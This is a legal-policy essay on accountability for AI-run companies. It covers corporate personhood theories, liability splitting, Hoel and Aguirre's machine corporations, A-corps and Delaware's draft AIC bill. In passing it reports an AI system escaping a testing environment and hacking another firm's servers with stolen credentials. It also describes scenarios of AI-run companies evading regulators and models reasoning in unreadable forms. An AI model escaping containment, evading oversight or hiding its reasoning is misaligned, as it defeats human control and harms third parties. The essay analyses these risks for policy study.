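Bryson and her co-authors objected to creating a new kind of legal person, and the test company is already a legal person of an existing kind. Their argument still bears on how far its rights should extend. They would have no obvious reason to object if the shop could recover money from a supplier who cheated it, provided its own victims could recover money from it in the same way. They would have more reason to oppose rights that let the shop keep secrets from those victims or outspend them in a campaign.

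### Jackson's three false choices

Weighing effects requires deciding whose interests count and how much, and Dewey's definition of a person does not settle that. Jackson (2019) builds on Dewey in *Corporate Autonomy* and tries to settle it. Like Dewey, Jackson thinks a company's rights should not depend on whether it is a fiction, a group of individuals or a real agent. Jackson argues that the law should start from the equal worth of human beings and consider how a company's rights affect them.

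Jackson argues that the older theories force three false choices on anyone who uses them:

- **Public or private.** Concession theorists place a company on the state's side of a line, and the other theorists place it on the private side. Jackson thinks nobody can find the line by looking at the company, because deciding what the state may regulate is the very question in dispute.
- **Enacted law or a higher morality.** The theories look for the source of a company's rights either in a legislature's decision or in principles that exist before any legislature. In a constitutional democracy, Jackson replies, citizens settle their moral disagreements through the law they make together.
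- **Rights or democracy.** The theories treat a right as a limit on what the majority may do. Jackson sees the two as dependent on each other, since citizens need rights to take part in politics and need politics to work out their rights.

The choice between rights and democracy matters most for the advertisement. In the usual argument, either the shop has a right that overrides the legislature or the legislature may do as it likes. Jackson would have a court ask whose freedom the ban protects and whose it restricts. The court would consider both the voters who want to read the advertisement and those whom many such advertisements might drown out.

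Jackson also has a positive theory, which starts from the human right to associate. A company can claim some independence from the state as a way for people to exercise that right. The claim is convincing only if the company's purposes are those of its people, so Jackson would make strong rights depend on giving them a voice in its decisions. The test company has nobody to give a voice to, so under this theory it could not claim the freedom to campaign, although its customers and creditors would keep whatever claims they have as individuals.

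American courts are unlikely to adopt Jackson's condition, because it would also take political rights away from most large companies. Even the bakery might not meet it if its employees have no say in what it does.

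## Checking who pays and who can be punished

The case for letting the test company sue its supplier is stronger if people the shop harms can also sue it and collect. Suppose one of its rechargeable lamps overheats and destroys a customer's kitchen. The customer can sue the shop and take what is in its bank account. If Joan and Peter's company had sold the lamp, she would have had other ways to get paid and the state would have had other ways to punish somebody, but most of those depend on there being people to pursue.

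### What keeps an ordinary company answerable

A company pays damages and fines out of its own property, whoever owns the company. The shop may be a better debtor than the bakery in one respect, since no member takes money out each year. But no member will put money in either, whereas Joan might sell her car to save the bakery. If the shop's AI system transfers money to avoid a judgment, creditors can ask a court to reverse the transfer, as they could with any company.

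Judges pierce the veil when members gave a company far too little money for its business, mixed its money with their own, or used it as a cover for fraud. The founder could be liable for abuses from her time as a member. Some courts have also held people liable who dominated a company without formally owning it, so she may still be at risk if her password works. If she has given up all control, the court will find no person to hold liable for later abuses.

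Attribution makes the bakery pay when Ahmed hits a cyclist on his delivery round, because he is its employee and was doing its work. It fits software badly, because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it rather than as an agent. This helps the customer with the burned kitchen in one way, because the shop cannot claim that an employee was acting outside the job. But unless she can show that the lamp was defective, she has to prove that the shop itself was careless, and it is hard to say how much care to expect from a company with no people in it.

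Ahmed can also go to prison if he commits a crime. *How to Count AIs* explains why this matters with the example of a Walmart employee who murders people. Walmart could rarely have known this would happen, while the employee could have prevented the murders by not committing them, so a law that punished only Walmart would not reach the person best able to prevent them. Software has no equivalent of prison. *Law at the Speed of AI* attributes this to AI systems' lack of humanlike bodies and feelings that a punishment could affect.

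As Alexander and Simon point out, a state can still dissolve the shop, but the threat is a weaker deterrent than it is for Joan, who is careful because she would lose a business she spent years building. If the state dissolves the shop, no member loses anything, and the same AI system could run another shop the next day if somebody set one up.

### Proving what a company intended

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and American federal courts usually determine a company's state of mind from an employee's. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), an assistant traffic manager paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The Supreme Court upheld fines of $108,000 against the railroad, holding that Congress could treat his act and intent as the railroad's because he was doing its business.

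Courts have relaxed the rule slightly. In 1987 a US federal appeals court let a jury add together what several Bank of New England employees knew, even if no single employee knew enough to be guilty. Judges have been much more reluctant to combine employees' states of mind to establish intent. English courts traditionally considered only the few people who counted as a company's "directing mind". In 2023 Parliament extended the rule to senior managers for economic crimes.

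All these rules depend on what human beings knew or wanted. Suppose the police are right that the test company sold stolen goods. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company knew, and could not rely on any employee's knowledge to do so. A court could go further and treat the AI system's reasoning as the company's. If the logs show that the system noticed a price far below wholesale, inferred that the goods were stolen and bought them anyway, most people would say that the company knew. But judges usually read criminal statutes narrowly, so it would be better for a legislature to settle the point. The Delaware bill is an attempt to do so.

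Markovic (2026) reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that Hoel and Aguirre also foresee a practical difficulty, since they expect the evidence of intent to lie in reasoning logs that could run to millions or billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read.

The volume of logs seems manageable, since prosecutors can search them with software. Under *Hale*, the shop cannot withhold them on the ground that they incriminate it. A full record of how a decision was made is more than prosecutors get from a human manager. Unreadable reasoning would be a greater obstacle, because a jury would have to infer intent from conduct alone.

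Prosecutors could instead pursue the people who built the system, but intent is a problem there too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some legal experts think criminal investigations of such attacks would face an extremely high burden, since there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to hack into other networks. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares the developers to someone who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could. This is a much better argument for making the owner pay damages than for convicting the owner of a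 crime that requires intent.

### One company or twenty

If punishment is unreliable, a lot depends on who pays for harm. Suppose the lamps have a 1 percent chance each year of causing fires that do $10 million of harm. Testing every batch at a laboratory would remove the risk and cost $15,000 a year.

On average the fires cost the public $100,000 a year, which is 1 percent of $10 million, so the tests are well worth buying. But the seller decides whether to buy them, and it can lose only what it has. Somebody with $2 million could put it all into one company, or split it among twenty companies and have one of them sell the lamps.

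| | One company holding $2 million | One of twenty companies holding $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm to other people per year | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| The most the company can pay after a fire | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Average liability per year | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of the tests per year | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Effect of buying the tests | Saves $5,000 | Loses $14,000 |

The large company buys the tests and the small one does not, although the fires are equally likely and equally bad. Even the large company would refuse a test costing $25,000. The $15,000 test is worth buying only if a company has at least $1.5 million to lose, so just splitting the $2 million between two companies would stop the testing.

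People split businesses into thinly funded companies long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi hit a pedestrian. The company that owned the taxi had only two cabs and carried the minimum insurance of $10,000. According to the complaint, Carlton owned shares in ten such companies. New York's highest court refused to make him pay personally just because he had split up the business this way. But it distinguished this from a claim that the ten companies were really one business, which might let a victim collect from the other nine. The distinction is useful for AI-run companies because a court can treat several companies as one without finding a human behind them.

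Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI makes such splitting much easier. He treats personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability and examines when that is compatible with efficient care, which means, roughly, that people take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) sets out his argument.

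An owner can create another AI-run company at almost no cost, whereas another taxi company needs drivers, cabs and a bookkeeper. Zucca concludes that minimum capital requirements for each company then become ineffective. Suppose a law required a lamp business of this size to hold $2 million and smaller ones to hold proportionately less. An owner could comply by dividing the sales among twenty companies with $100,000 each, and a fire victim could still collect only $100,000.

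### When every company has the same defect

Now suppose all twenty companies sell lamps on the original scale, each with its own 1 percent risk. The average harm is $2 million a year. If the accidents are unrelated, there will be no fires in about 82 years out of 100, and two or more companies will have fires in fewer than 2 years out of 100. An insurer or a common fund holding $20 million could pay every victim in about 999 years out of 1,000. This is the usual answer to companies too small to pay, and it works because the accidents are unrelated.

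Suppose instead that the twenty companies use the same AI model, and the whole risk comes from one flaw that makes it approve the same unsafe charger. In one year out of 100, all twenty companies cause fires that do $200 million in harm, and in the other years nothing happens. The average harm is still $2 million a year, but the $20 million fund now covers a tenth of the loss. Without the fund, the victims get the companies' combined $2 million, or one cent per dollar lost.

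The shared flaw also changes who can prevent the harm. Suppose the model's developer could remove the flaw by spending $500,000 a year on better checks, which would be worthwhile to avoid $2 million of average harm. The twenty companies would not pay for the checks, because together they have only $2 million to lose, and a 1 percent chance of losing it costs them $20,000 a year on average. The developer will pay only if it bears enough of the loss itself, and Zucca says it bears a small fraction under current rules.

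Zucca compares this arrangement to a securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors. The developer is like the lender because it creates the risk and passes it on. The victims are like investors with the first claim on the money, but they cannot set a price for the risk they take.

Regulators make lenders who bundle loans keep at least 5 percent of the risk, so that they have a reason to lend carefully. In the lamp example, the companies would leave $198 million unpaid. Bearing 5 percent of that would cost the developer an average of $99,000 a year, so it would still refuse to spend $500,000. Zucca thinks the developer would need to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies cannot pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work it does, it would need to bear the full harm.

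Zucca also criticises capital rules that copy insurance regulation, which requires insurers to hold enough money to survive 99.5 percent of years. Suppose the flaw in the AI model has a 0.4 percent chance of causing the fires in a given year. The companies could hold no capital against it and still meet the standard, because they would be solvent in 99.6 percent of years. The fires would cause an average of $800,000 of harm a year, but preventing them would not reduce the capital the companies had to hold.

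Three changes would make limited liability compatible with efficient care, on Zucca's account:

- Companies under common control would answer for one another's harm.
- Developers would be liable for harm that defects in their models cause, and would hold capital to pay for it.
- Regulators would judge a capital rule by whether it encourages care as well as by whether it keeps companies solvent.

The argument is theoretical, and companies have other reasons to be careful. A shop whose lamps catch fire loses customers, but that matters less to a company that can be replaced by another with a new name and no bad reviews.

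Memberless companies would also make the rule on common control harder to apply. A court can treat all twenty companies as one if the same person owns them, but if nobody owns them, it has to decide what control means. Using the same AI model cannot be enough to show common control, since thousands of unrelated businesses may use it. Shared instructions, shared bank accounts or a habit of moving money between the companies would be better evidence.

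### Machine corporations

Hoel and Aguirre's main concern in *The Rights Monster* is deliberate misconduct. They call companies run entirely by AI "machine corporations", or M-corps, and argue that these would escape much of the accountability that normally goes with corporate rights.

Suppose an illegal sales practice would earn a company $500,000 and carries a 20 percent chance of a $1 million fine. The fine costs $200,000 on average, so a company that cares only about money goes ahead. A human manager makes the same calculation but also faces some chance of prison, and may decide that no bonus is worth it. Raising the fine to $10 million would make no difference to a company that owns $300,000, because that is the most it can lose.

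Markovic describes a scenario in which a large group of such companies registers in a permissive jurisdiction and does business elsewhere. When regulators act against one company, the others respond in court and move property faster than the regulators can react. Security specialists know a similar pattern from attacks in which one person operates many false identities. In Markovic's scenario, each identity would be a registered company with its own right to sue.

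The scenario combines several tactics that human fraudsters already use, and courts can freeze assets and treat related companies as one. The speed and low cost would be new. It is uncertain whether a group of AI systems could keep this up against banks and courts that also use AI. Hoel and Aguirre are openly arguing for one side.

Their central remedy is a rule that a company may form or do business in a jurisdiction only if a human being whom officials can identify really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They would add a national register that ties each AI agent to a human supervisor, much as a licence plate ties a car to its owner. They would also ban AI reasoning that people cannot read and shift more liability to developers who build opaque agents. They suggest that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, could help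 cut M-corps off from banks.

*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) describes a similar system of identity checks that entities would have to pass before they could do certain things. The system keeps an entity dormant if the chain of control behind it, whether made up of shell companies or machines, leads to neither a human being nor an accountable fiduciary. The test company would fail this check, and so would two companies that own each other.

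Hoel and Aguirre admit that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the responsible human. This is probably the most serious weakness of their plan. A student paid $100 a month to be the human in charge of 400 companies could satisfy the register without controlling any of them, and sending him to prison would not deter the software. A court would have to determine who really had control, which raises the questions about passwords and amendment clauses again. Hoel and Aguirre also have not settled how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another.

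### The Algorithmic Corporation

Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib also worry about anonymous AI systems, but their solution is to create more AI-run companies. *How to Count AIs* describes a homeowner who asks an AI system to speed up the internet connection. The system starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies, and some of those models start others. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because something has been using a defence contractor's network. Most of the software involved no longer exists, and nobody can say which part of it did what, or for whom.

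One proposed solution is the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Unlike an LLC in many states, it would have to disclose its owners, and a change of ownership would take effect only once publicly recorded.

Each A-corp would have a secure digital key, and the law would recognise an act as the company's only if it carried the key or a permission derived from it. The AI manager could let one copy of itself read network settings and another spend up to $100. Investigators could trace an act back through these permissions to the company and its owners. The A-corp could not argue that one of its AI systems had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise that system as a separate actor.

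This would solve much of the attribution problem in the homeowner's case. It would also help in an ordinary case like the test company's, where a judge must decide whether the shop's software or somebody with a password placed an order. But it helps only with systems that use the keys, and Arbel and colleagues accept that legislators may eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for capable AI agents.

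They also want the law to influence AI systems directly, because a careful owner often can't predict or monitor what a system does. They illustrate the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment will never change Betty's behaviour. If the twins share all their goals, punishing one while the other keeps the money won't work either. A penalty works only if it falls on whatever has the goals, and with thousands of copies of several models, nobody knows where one agent stops and another begins.

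Arbel and colleagues predict that A-corps would solve this problem themselves. Any AI system needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, and the A-corp would own both. The system that holds the key would therefore share full control only with systems it expected to have the same goals. Their example is two copies of one model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. The copy with the key might let the other research taxis to the airport, and give it more authority later if it proved reliable. An A-corp that shared control carelessly would waste its money, run out of computing power and close. The survivors would behave like single agents with stable goals, and would avoid causing harm because paying damages would reduce their resources.

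The first half of this prediction is plausible, since human firms also limit what new employees can sign. In an online simulation by Arbel and colleagues, language models change their behaviour as legal penalties change, which supports the more basic claim that AI systems can respond to incentives. Neither the comparison nor the simulation shows that groups of AI systems will settle into stable companies. Selection also depends on some companies failing, and a company that fails because it chose its managers badly may leave victims unpaid. A company might even be coherent and careful with its money because it had learned to leave the losses with other people.

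Zucca's argument is a bigger problem for the prediction. Arbel and colleagues think, as they explain in a footnote, that registration and capital costs would discourage AI systems from creating huge numbers of A-corps, and that splitting up would interfere with a company's work. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with customers. But in the lamp example, an owner needs only a few companies to escape most of the liability. Moving from one company to twenty saves the owner $14,000 a year, which is worthwhile if the nineteen extra companies cost less than about $735 each to maintain. Public ownership records would at least make the splitting visible, and a court could then treat the companies as one.

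### Chesterman's objection and California's rule

Chesterman argues that legal personality for AI systems could reverse accountability by letting engineers and developers build autonomy into a system and then disclaim control over it, much as companies already let shareholders avoid some losses. Chesterman warns that the result could be "responsibility without retribution". A court could name the AI system in its judgment, but the judgment would punish nobody and might leave victims without compensation.

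This objection is strongest against an AI person with no owner and no money. The A-corp has human owners. Chesterman accepts that legislators could create corporate structures for AI systems if any limit on liability were transparent and followed the rules for other companies. But Arbel and colleagues would give the owners limited liability by default. If an A-corp with only $100,000 did $10 million of harm even though its owner took reasonable care, the victims would recover 1 percent of their losses and nobody would be punished.

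Arbel and colleagues reply that making the owner pay would deter nothing if the owner could not practicably have prevented the harm. They overlook that people who must pay for accidents they cannot prevent may decide to run fewer dangerous businesses. Their reply also does not address the customer with the burned kitchen, who wants compensation whether or not it deters anyone. They would, however, consider unlimited liability for owners if experience showed a need for it.

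Chesterman would rather strengthen existing law, with code that investigators can trace, strict duties to oversee AI systems, and money set aside to cover potential harm. Whoever used an algorithm would be responsible for its mistakes, as a writer is for a slip of the pen.

California has enacted part of this approach. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. The customer with the burned kitchen could therefore sue the shop, the firm that adapted its software and the developer of the underlying model, and none of them could use that defense.

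AB 316 removes one defence but does not make anybody automatically liable. The customer still has to prove her case against each defendant, for example by showing that the developer was careless. The developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that somebody else was at fault. So the law falls short of Zucca's recommendation that developers bear nearly all of the unpaid loss. It also does little for the customer if the only defendant she can reach is a memberless company with $4,000 in its account. It might help her against the founder, who chose the AI system and set it running, though the founder would argue that she stopped using it when she withdrew.

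### Duties without constitutional rights

Accountability does not require an AI system to be a legal person. If Joan ran an AI-managed lamp shop in her own name, without an LLC, she would owe the full amount of any judgment against it. Creating the LLC reduces what victims can recover from her. Where there is a human owner or a solvent developer, a good liability rule could provide anything that making the software a legal person would add.

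A company's legal personhood is more useful when no human owns the company, because it gives victims a defendant with a bank account. Even then, personhood is convenient but not necessary. Courts have long let people bring proceedings against a ship itself when its owners were abroad or unknown. In the *Malek Adhel* case (1844), the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a ship whose captain had attacked other vessels, although the owners were innocent and nobody thought the ship had rights. A legislature could similarly let victims claim directly against the money and equipment that an AI system uses, regardless of who owns them.

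Duties and constitutional rights don't have to come together either. Chesterman recounts how American courts refused personhood to two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, reasoning partly that rights presuppose duties a chimpanzee cannot bear. Critics answered that infants have rights and no duties. Conversely, companies must pay taxes, obey safety laws and hand over records that incriminate them, and no court has made these duties depend on their freedom to campaign. A state can therefore require the test company to carry insurance, keep readable logs and name a responsible human without first deciding whether it has a right to free speech. Salib and Goldstein also leave political speech out of the rights they propose.

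Some procedural rights do come with duties, because a court can't reliably enforce a duty against a defendant that has no chance to answer. Before a court takes the shop's money for the burned kitchen, it has to notify the shop and let a lawyer argue that another company made the lamp. In the *Malek Adhel*, the ship's owners could appear and defend their property. This supports the hearing the shop wants before the state dissolves it, at least where its money is at stake. It doesn't support the political advertisement, and it weighs against withholding the server logs, since victims and prosecutors may need them to find out what the company knew.

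The risk that the shop cannot pay may also justify conditions on the lamp claim. A supplier who wins might be unable to recover its legal costs from a company with no owner and an empty account. Courts can already order some plaintiffs to deposit money for the other side's costs before a case goes ahead, and a judge could reasonably do so here. If the supplier has a claim against the shop, the judge can deduct what the shop owes from what the supplier owes.

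## Writing or judging a statute on AI-run companies

A judge can order a deposit only after a dispute reaches court. A legislature can set conditions before anyone registers an AI-run company, but it has to answer many of the same questions. It must decide whether a human has to own the company, how much money the company must hold, whose knowledge counts as the company's, when the owner pays, who can close the company, and what the company may do.

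The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, dated June 2, 2026, contains an answer to each of them. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) and a regulatory sandbox, or supervised trial, for the new form. An AI agent would manage each AIC. The draft defines an AI agent as software that pursues predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". A state committee would choose the participants and could exempt them from particular state rules.

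### Whether a human must own the company

Under the draft, an AIC has exactly one member, which may be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. The member's name appears on the certificate of formation, and a sale takes effect only when somebody amends the certificate. Any sale of less than the whole interest is void, so the test company's founder could not sell a token 1 percent to a cousin. She also could not withdraw, because the draft has no procedure for it. She would have to transfer the whole company or close it.

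An AIC with no member dissolves at once, and the operating agreement cannot change this. The rule prevents Bayern's memberless LLC, which depends on an agreement that extends Delaware's 90-day period. It may be too strict where the owner is human. Membership ends at death, so the company would dissolve that day, before an heir could take over. A 90-day period that no agreement could extend would protect the business and still rule out permanently memberless companies.

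The draft also stops one AIC from being the member of another, so two of them cannot own each other directly. But this restriction goes only one step up the chain, and a founder could probably get round it with an ordinary LLC:

1. She forms an LLC and leaves its decisions to software.
2. The LLC forms an AIC and becomes its only member.
3. The LLC admits the AIC as a second member.
4. She withdraws from the LLC.

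The LLC and the AIC now own each other. Each has a member, and no AIC owns another AIC, but no human owns any part of either. The state committee could refuse such an applicant if it noticed the plan in time, and owning the LLC would have to fit the AIC's stated purpose. I found nothing else in the draft that would prevent this arrangement.

During the trial, every AIC would have at least one company as an owner. An applicant must be an "entity", which the draft defines to exclude individuals, so no human could own a trial AIC directly.

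The draft does require a human contact, called the member representative. The member chooses this person to act for it, and the AIC's registered agent must hold their name and contact details. The representative accepts the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts, so a judge has somebody to summon. But the representative need not own or control anything and does not owe the AIC's debts, so the student on $100 a month would qualify.

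If a drafter wants the company to have a human owner, the statute should require every line of ownership to end at living people or at a body with human trustees, and should dissolve the company if that stops being true. The committee may add conditions for applicants, so it could impose this requirement during the trial. A legislature that later made the AIC permanent would have to write the requirement into the statute.

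### How much capital

The draft requires an AIC to be "adequately capitalized", which means meeting five conditions. The company must be able to continue in business, have enough capital for the kind of business it does, and pay its debts on time. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to cash. The draft leaves the minimum for the Secretary of State to set.

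Suppose the minimum is $100,000. An AIC that sells lamps has $150,000 in cash, $60,000 of stock and $40,000 of debts. Then one of its lamps starts a fire, and the victim wins a $300,000 judgment.

| | Before the fire | After the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $210,000 | $210,000 |
| Liabilities | $40,000 | $340,000 |
| Assets it needs | More than $140,000 | More than $440,000 |
| Shortfall | None | Just over $230,000 |

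The member must make any further contributions needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalized, and a creditor can enforce this duty on the AIC's behalf. Read literally, this duty would let the victim make the member put in more than $230,000, which would pay the judgment in full. That comes close to unlimited liability. Yet under the draft, the member is not liable for the AIC's debts, either directly or "by way of contribution or otherwise".

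A court would have to reconcile the two clauses. It might hold that the member must give the business enough money to cover ordinary risks but need not pay for a disaster, since the drafters plainly meant to limit liability. The legislature should settle the question itself, because the answer determines who pays for most serious accidents.

Even under the broad reading, a claimant can recover from the member only what the member owns. In the trial the member is a company, whose owners also have limited liability. An applicant must also prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies, but the draft has no continuing test for the member. A drafter could require the member to carry insurance or post a bond for as long as the AIC trades.

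The draft limits each AIC to one member but does not limit a member to one AIC, so an owner could still divide a business into thinly funded companies. The annual tax of $1,000 per AIC would discourage this a little. In the lamp example, an owner with $2 million saved $14,000 a year by splitting it among twenty companies and skipping the safety tests. The tax on nineteen extra AICs would be $19,000, which is more than the owner saved. An owner who split the money among only four AICs would pay $3,000 in extra tax and face an average liability of $5,000 a year from the one that sells lamps, which is still $7,000 less than the $15,000 cost of the tests.

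Officials could object that $500,000 is too little capital for a business that might cause a $10 million fire. They would need to know about the other three companies to see why the owner chose that figure. Zucca's rule, which makes companies with a common owner liable for harm any of them causes, would remove the owner's incentive to choose it.

### Whose knowledge and intent count

The draft uses two presumptions to deal with the absence of human employees. It presumes that the AI agent and the AIC both know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably foresee.

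These would help if an AIC bought stolen stock at a price far below wholesale. A customer suing over it would not have to find the log entry where the software inferred that the goods were stolen.

The words "can derive" are broad, however. A model trained on much of the internet might be able to work out from one old forum post that a particular charger overheats. The AIC would then presumably know this, though a human shopkeeper who never saw the post would not. This may be a sensible policy for damages, since the company can search for such warnings more easily than its customers can. But it comes close to making the company pay for every harm that somebody could have predicted. A legislature that wants that result should choose it openly. It should also specify what evidence would rebut the presumption, which the draft does not do.

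The draft's second presumption raises a constitutional problem in criminal cases. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a trial judge had violated due process by telling jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. Jurors might have thought the prosecution didn't have to prove intent. The draft's presumption is very similar, and companies have due process rights, so an AIC facing prosecution could raise the same objection. A safer criminal provision would treat the AI system's recorded reasoning as the company's and let the jury infer intent from it.

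The draft also applies the presumption about knowledge to both the agent and the AIC, but the presumption about intent only to the agent. Courts would probably extend the intent presumption to the AIC, because the manager acts as its agent, but a drafter could remove the doubt by adding the AIC to the clause. Neither presumption covers the member.

### When the shield falls

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who drafted the bill, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would enter the trial to test an autonomous business with a liability shield like that of any LLC.

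Part of the shield is the same. The new part limits two arguments that a victim might otherwise use against the owner. One is that the company was merely the owner's instrument, and the other is that the owner is liable under agency law, which makes people answer for those who act on their behalf. If the AIC was adequately capitalized when the harm happened, neither argument alone is enough to hold its member liable.

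The member is still liable for using the AIC to commit fraud or a "willful violation of law". The draft defines that phrase more broadly than its ordinary meaning, to include conduct by somebody who should have known that the law prohibited it. A member also loses protection by allowing business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The draft leaves people liable for their own conduct, so a victim could still argue that the member was careless in choosing the software.

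Law professors Andrew Baker of UC Berkeley and Ann Lipton have questioned the shield. Baker told the *Financial Times* that it looked too generous and that its supporters had not justified it enough, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

The comparison with an ordinary LLC is incomplete, because the cyclist whom Ahmed hits can still sue Ahmed, while an AIC's victims have no human manager to sue. The capital requirement is supposed to make up for this, so whether the liability shield is too generous depends heavily on the minimum capital, which the draft leaves to the Secretary of State.

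The draft would also extend the shield beyond Delaware, because Delaware law would govern the member's liability wherever the AIC does business. A business that deals with a trial AIC after receiving the required warnings accepts that only Delaware's Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury, can hear disputes over the transaction. The warnings must explain that the test is temporary, that the state does not endorse it and that the participants have a liability shield.

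Those customers would all be organisations. An AIC in the trial may test its product only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and individuals are not entities. On this wording, an AI-run lamp shop could sell to Joan's bakery but not to Joan. That would be a sensible limit on an experiment, since businesses can protect themselves better than most shoppers. But the draft often mentions consumer protection, so the drafters may not have intended this limit.

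### Who can close the company

Under the draft's permanent rules, a creditor, the Secretary of State or the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that has too little capital, acts outside its purpose, breaks the law or has had no AI agent for 30 days. The court can order a milder remedy instead.

The rules for the trial are much harsher. The Sandbox Administrator (the Secretary of State or someone the Secretary chooses) may immediately order an AIC to dissolve on reasonable grounds for believing that its owner has broken the rules or is about to. Conduct "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents" is also grounds for dissolution. The owner can appeal to the Sandbox Committee, but the Secretary of State chairs it, and the draft allows no further appeal.

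This is nearly the closure by letter that the test company wants to resist. Under a strict concession theory, the owner would have no complaint because they accepted these terms to get the company. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the case of a school security guard dismissed without a hearing. The Court held that a state may decide whether to create a property right, but the Constitution determines what procedure the state must follow before taking it away.

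A business with stock, contracts and a bank balance counts as property, though a temporary permit to take part in an experiment may not. An AIC would have a stronger claim to a hearing than the test company, because its member gets whatever remains after it pays its debts and so has something to lose. A court would probably hear the constitutional claim despite the clause against appeals. That might be awkward in Delaware, since the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court, or someone the Chief Justice chooses, sits on the committee. A better clause would let the administrator stop an AIC at once in an emergency and require a hearing before a neutral judge within, say, ten days.

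The draft does handle one practical problem well. Dissolving a company does not stop its software, so an applicant must swear that it is technically able to terminate the AI agent and must describe how it would quickly stop any unauthorised activity. A permanent statute should keep both conditions and add a regular test of the off switch, because a sworn statement from two years earlier is weak evidence that the switch still works.

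### Which rights the statute grants

An AIC can pursue any lawful purpose except banking, and can do whatever is necessary or convenient for its stated purpose. It can sue and be sued in its own name, but only the member may start a lawsuit for it. If an AIC had paid for 2,000 lamps that never arrived, its AI agent could not go to court until the member agreed.

Supporters have described this differently. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, wrote that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction". Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents might file and defend lawsuits. The drafters should change the clause, or its supporters should change their description. Requiring the member's consent would put a human check on litigation only if a human were behind the member.

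The draft settles most of the dispute over server logs in advance. A participant must keep its records, including all of the AI agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after the trial. It must give them to the administrator for audit on request, and the administrator may share them with other agencies or with a grand jury that subpoenas them. A company that joins on these terms has little basis to object when inspectors ask for the logs. Police who demanded them for an unrelated criminal case, without a warrant or subpoena, would have a weaker claim to them.

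The draft has no provision on political advertising. A campaign against a delivery tax might count as convenient for selling lamps, or it might fall outside the stated purpose, in which case an owner who allowed it could lose the shield. A prudent owner would therefore stay out of politics. If the legislature wants that result, it should write the limit into the statute, so that a court can judge it as a restriction on speech. Otherwise, it should state that advocacy related to the business falls within the purpose. A clause denying AICs all constitutional rights would achieve little, because courts decide who holds those rights.

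Most of the draft assumes the concession theory. The AIC has the powers listed in the statute, and the legislature reserves the right to amend or repeal the whole scheme, as states learned to do after *Dartmouth College*. The rule that only the member may sue is closer to the aggregate theory, since it leaves the company's rights with its owner. The presumptions about knowledge and intent would suit List, who thinks that software can have beliefs and goals. But a legislator could also adopt them simply to make cases easier to prove, and the draft counts an AI agent as a "person" only when it acts as manager.

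### The case for the trial and its prospects

Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay both have a stake in the framework. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the public-private partnership developing it. They argue that AI agents will trade whether or not the law provides for them, and that a ban would push them offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Giving an agent a registered company, they argue, would create a defendant with money and a record of what happened.

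Spotlight Delaware reports that Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the bill, similarly told its June meeting that nobody is clearly accountable today when an agent's transaction goes wrong. That overstates the problem, because people who use software are usually already responsible for what it does, and California's AB 316 prevents defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. His argument is much stronger for an agent whose user can't be found, but a user who wants to stay anonymous is unlikely to apply to a state committee.

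A stronger argument for the trial is that legislators would learn from it before writing permanent rules. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise a "full record", but the timetable makes this uncertain. The programme could start as late as six months after enactment and would last 30 months, and each test could take 24 months. The Act itself would expire 36 months after enactment, so a programme that started at the latest date would end on the same day as the Act. The committee would then have another six months to publish its final report, and interim reports are optional. Legislators might therefore have to decide whether to extend the Act before reading the final report.

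Outsiders could not easily fill the gap because, as Quinn notes, the draft exempts many of the records that companies submit from Delaware's freedom of information law. Publishing each AIC's complaints, judgments and unpaid debts would show whether the capital rules worked without revealing trade secrets.

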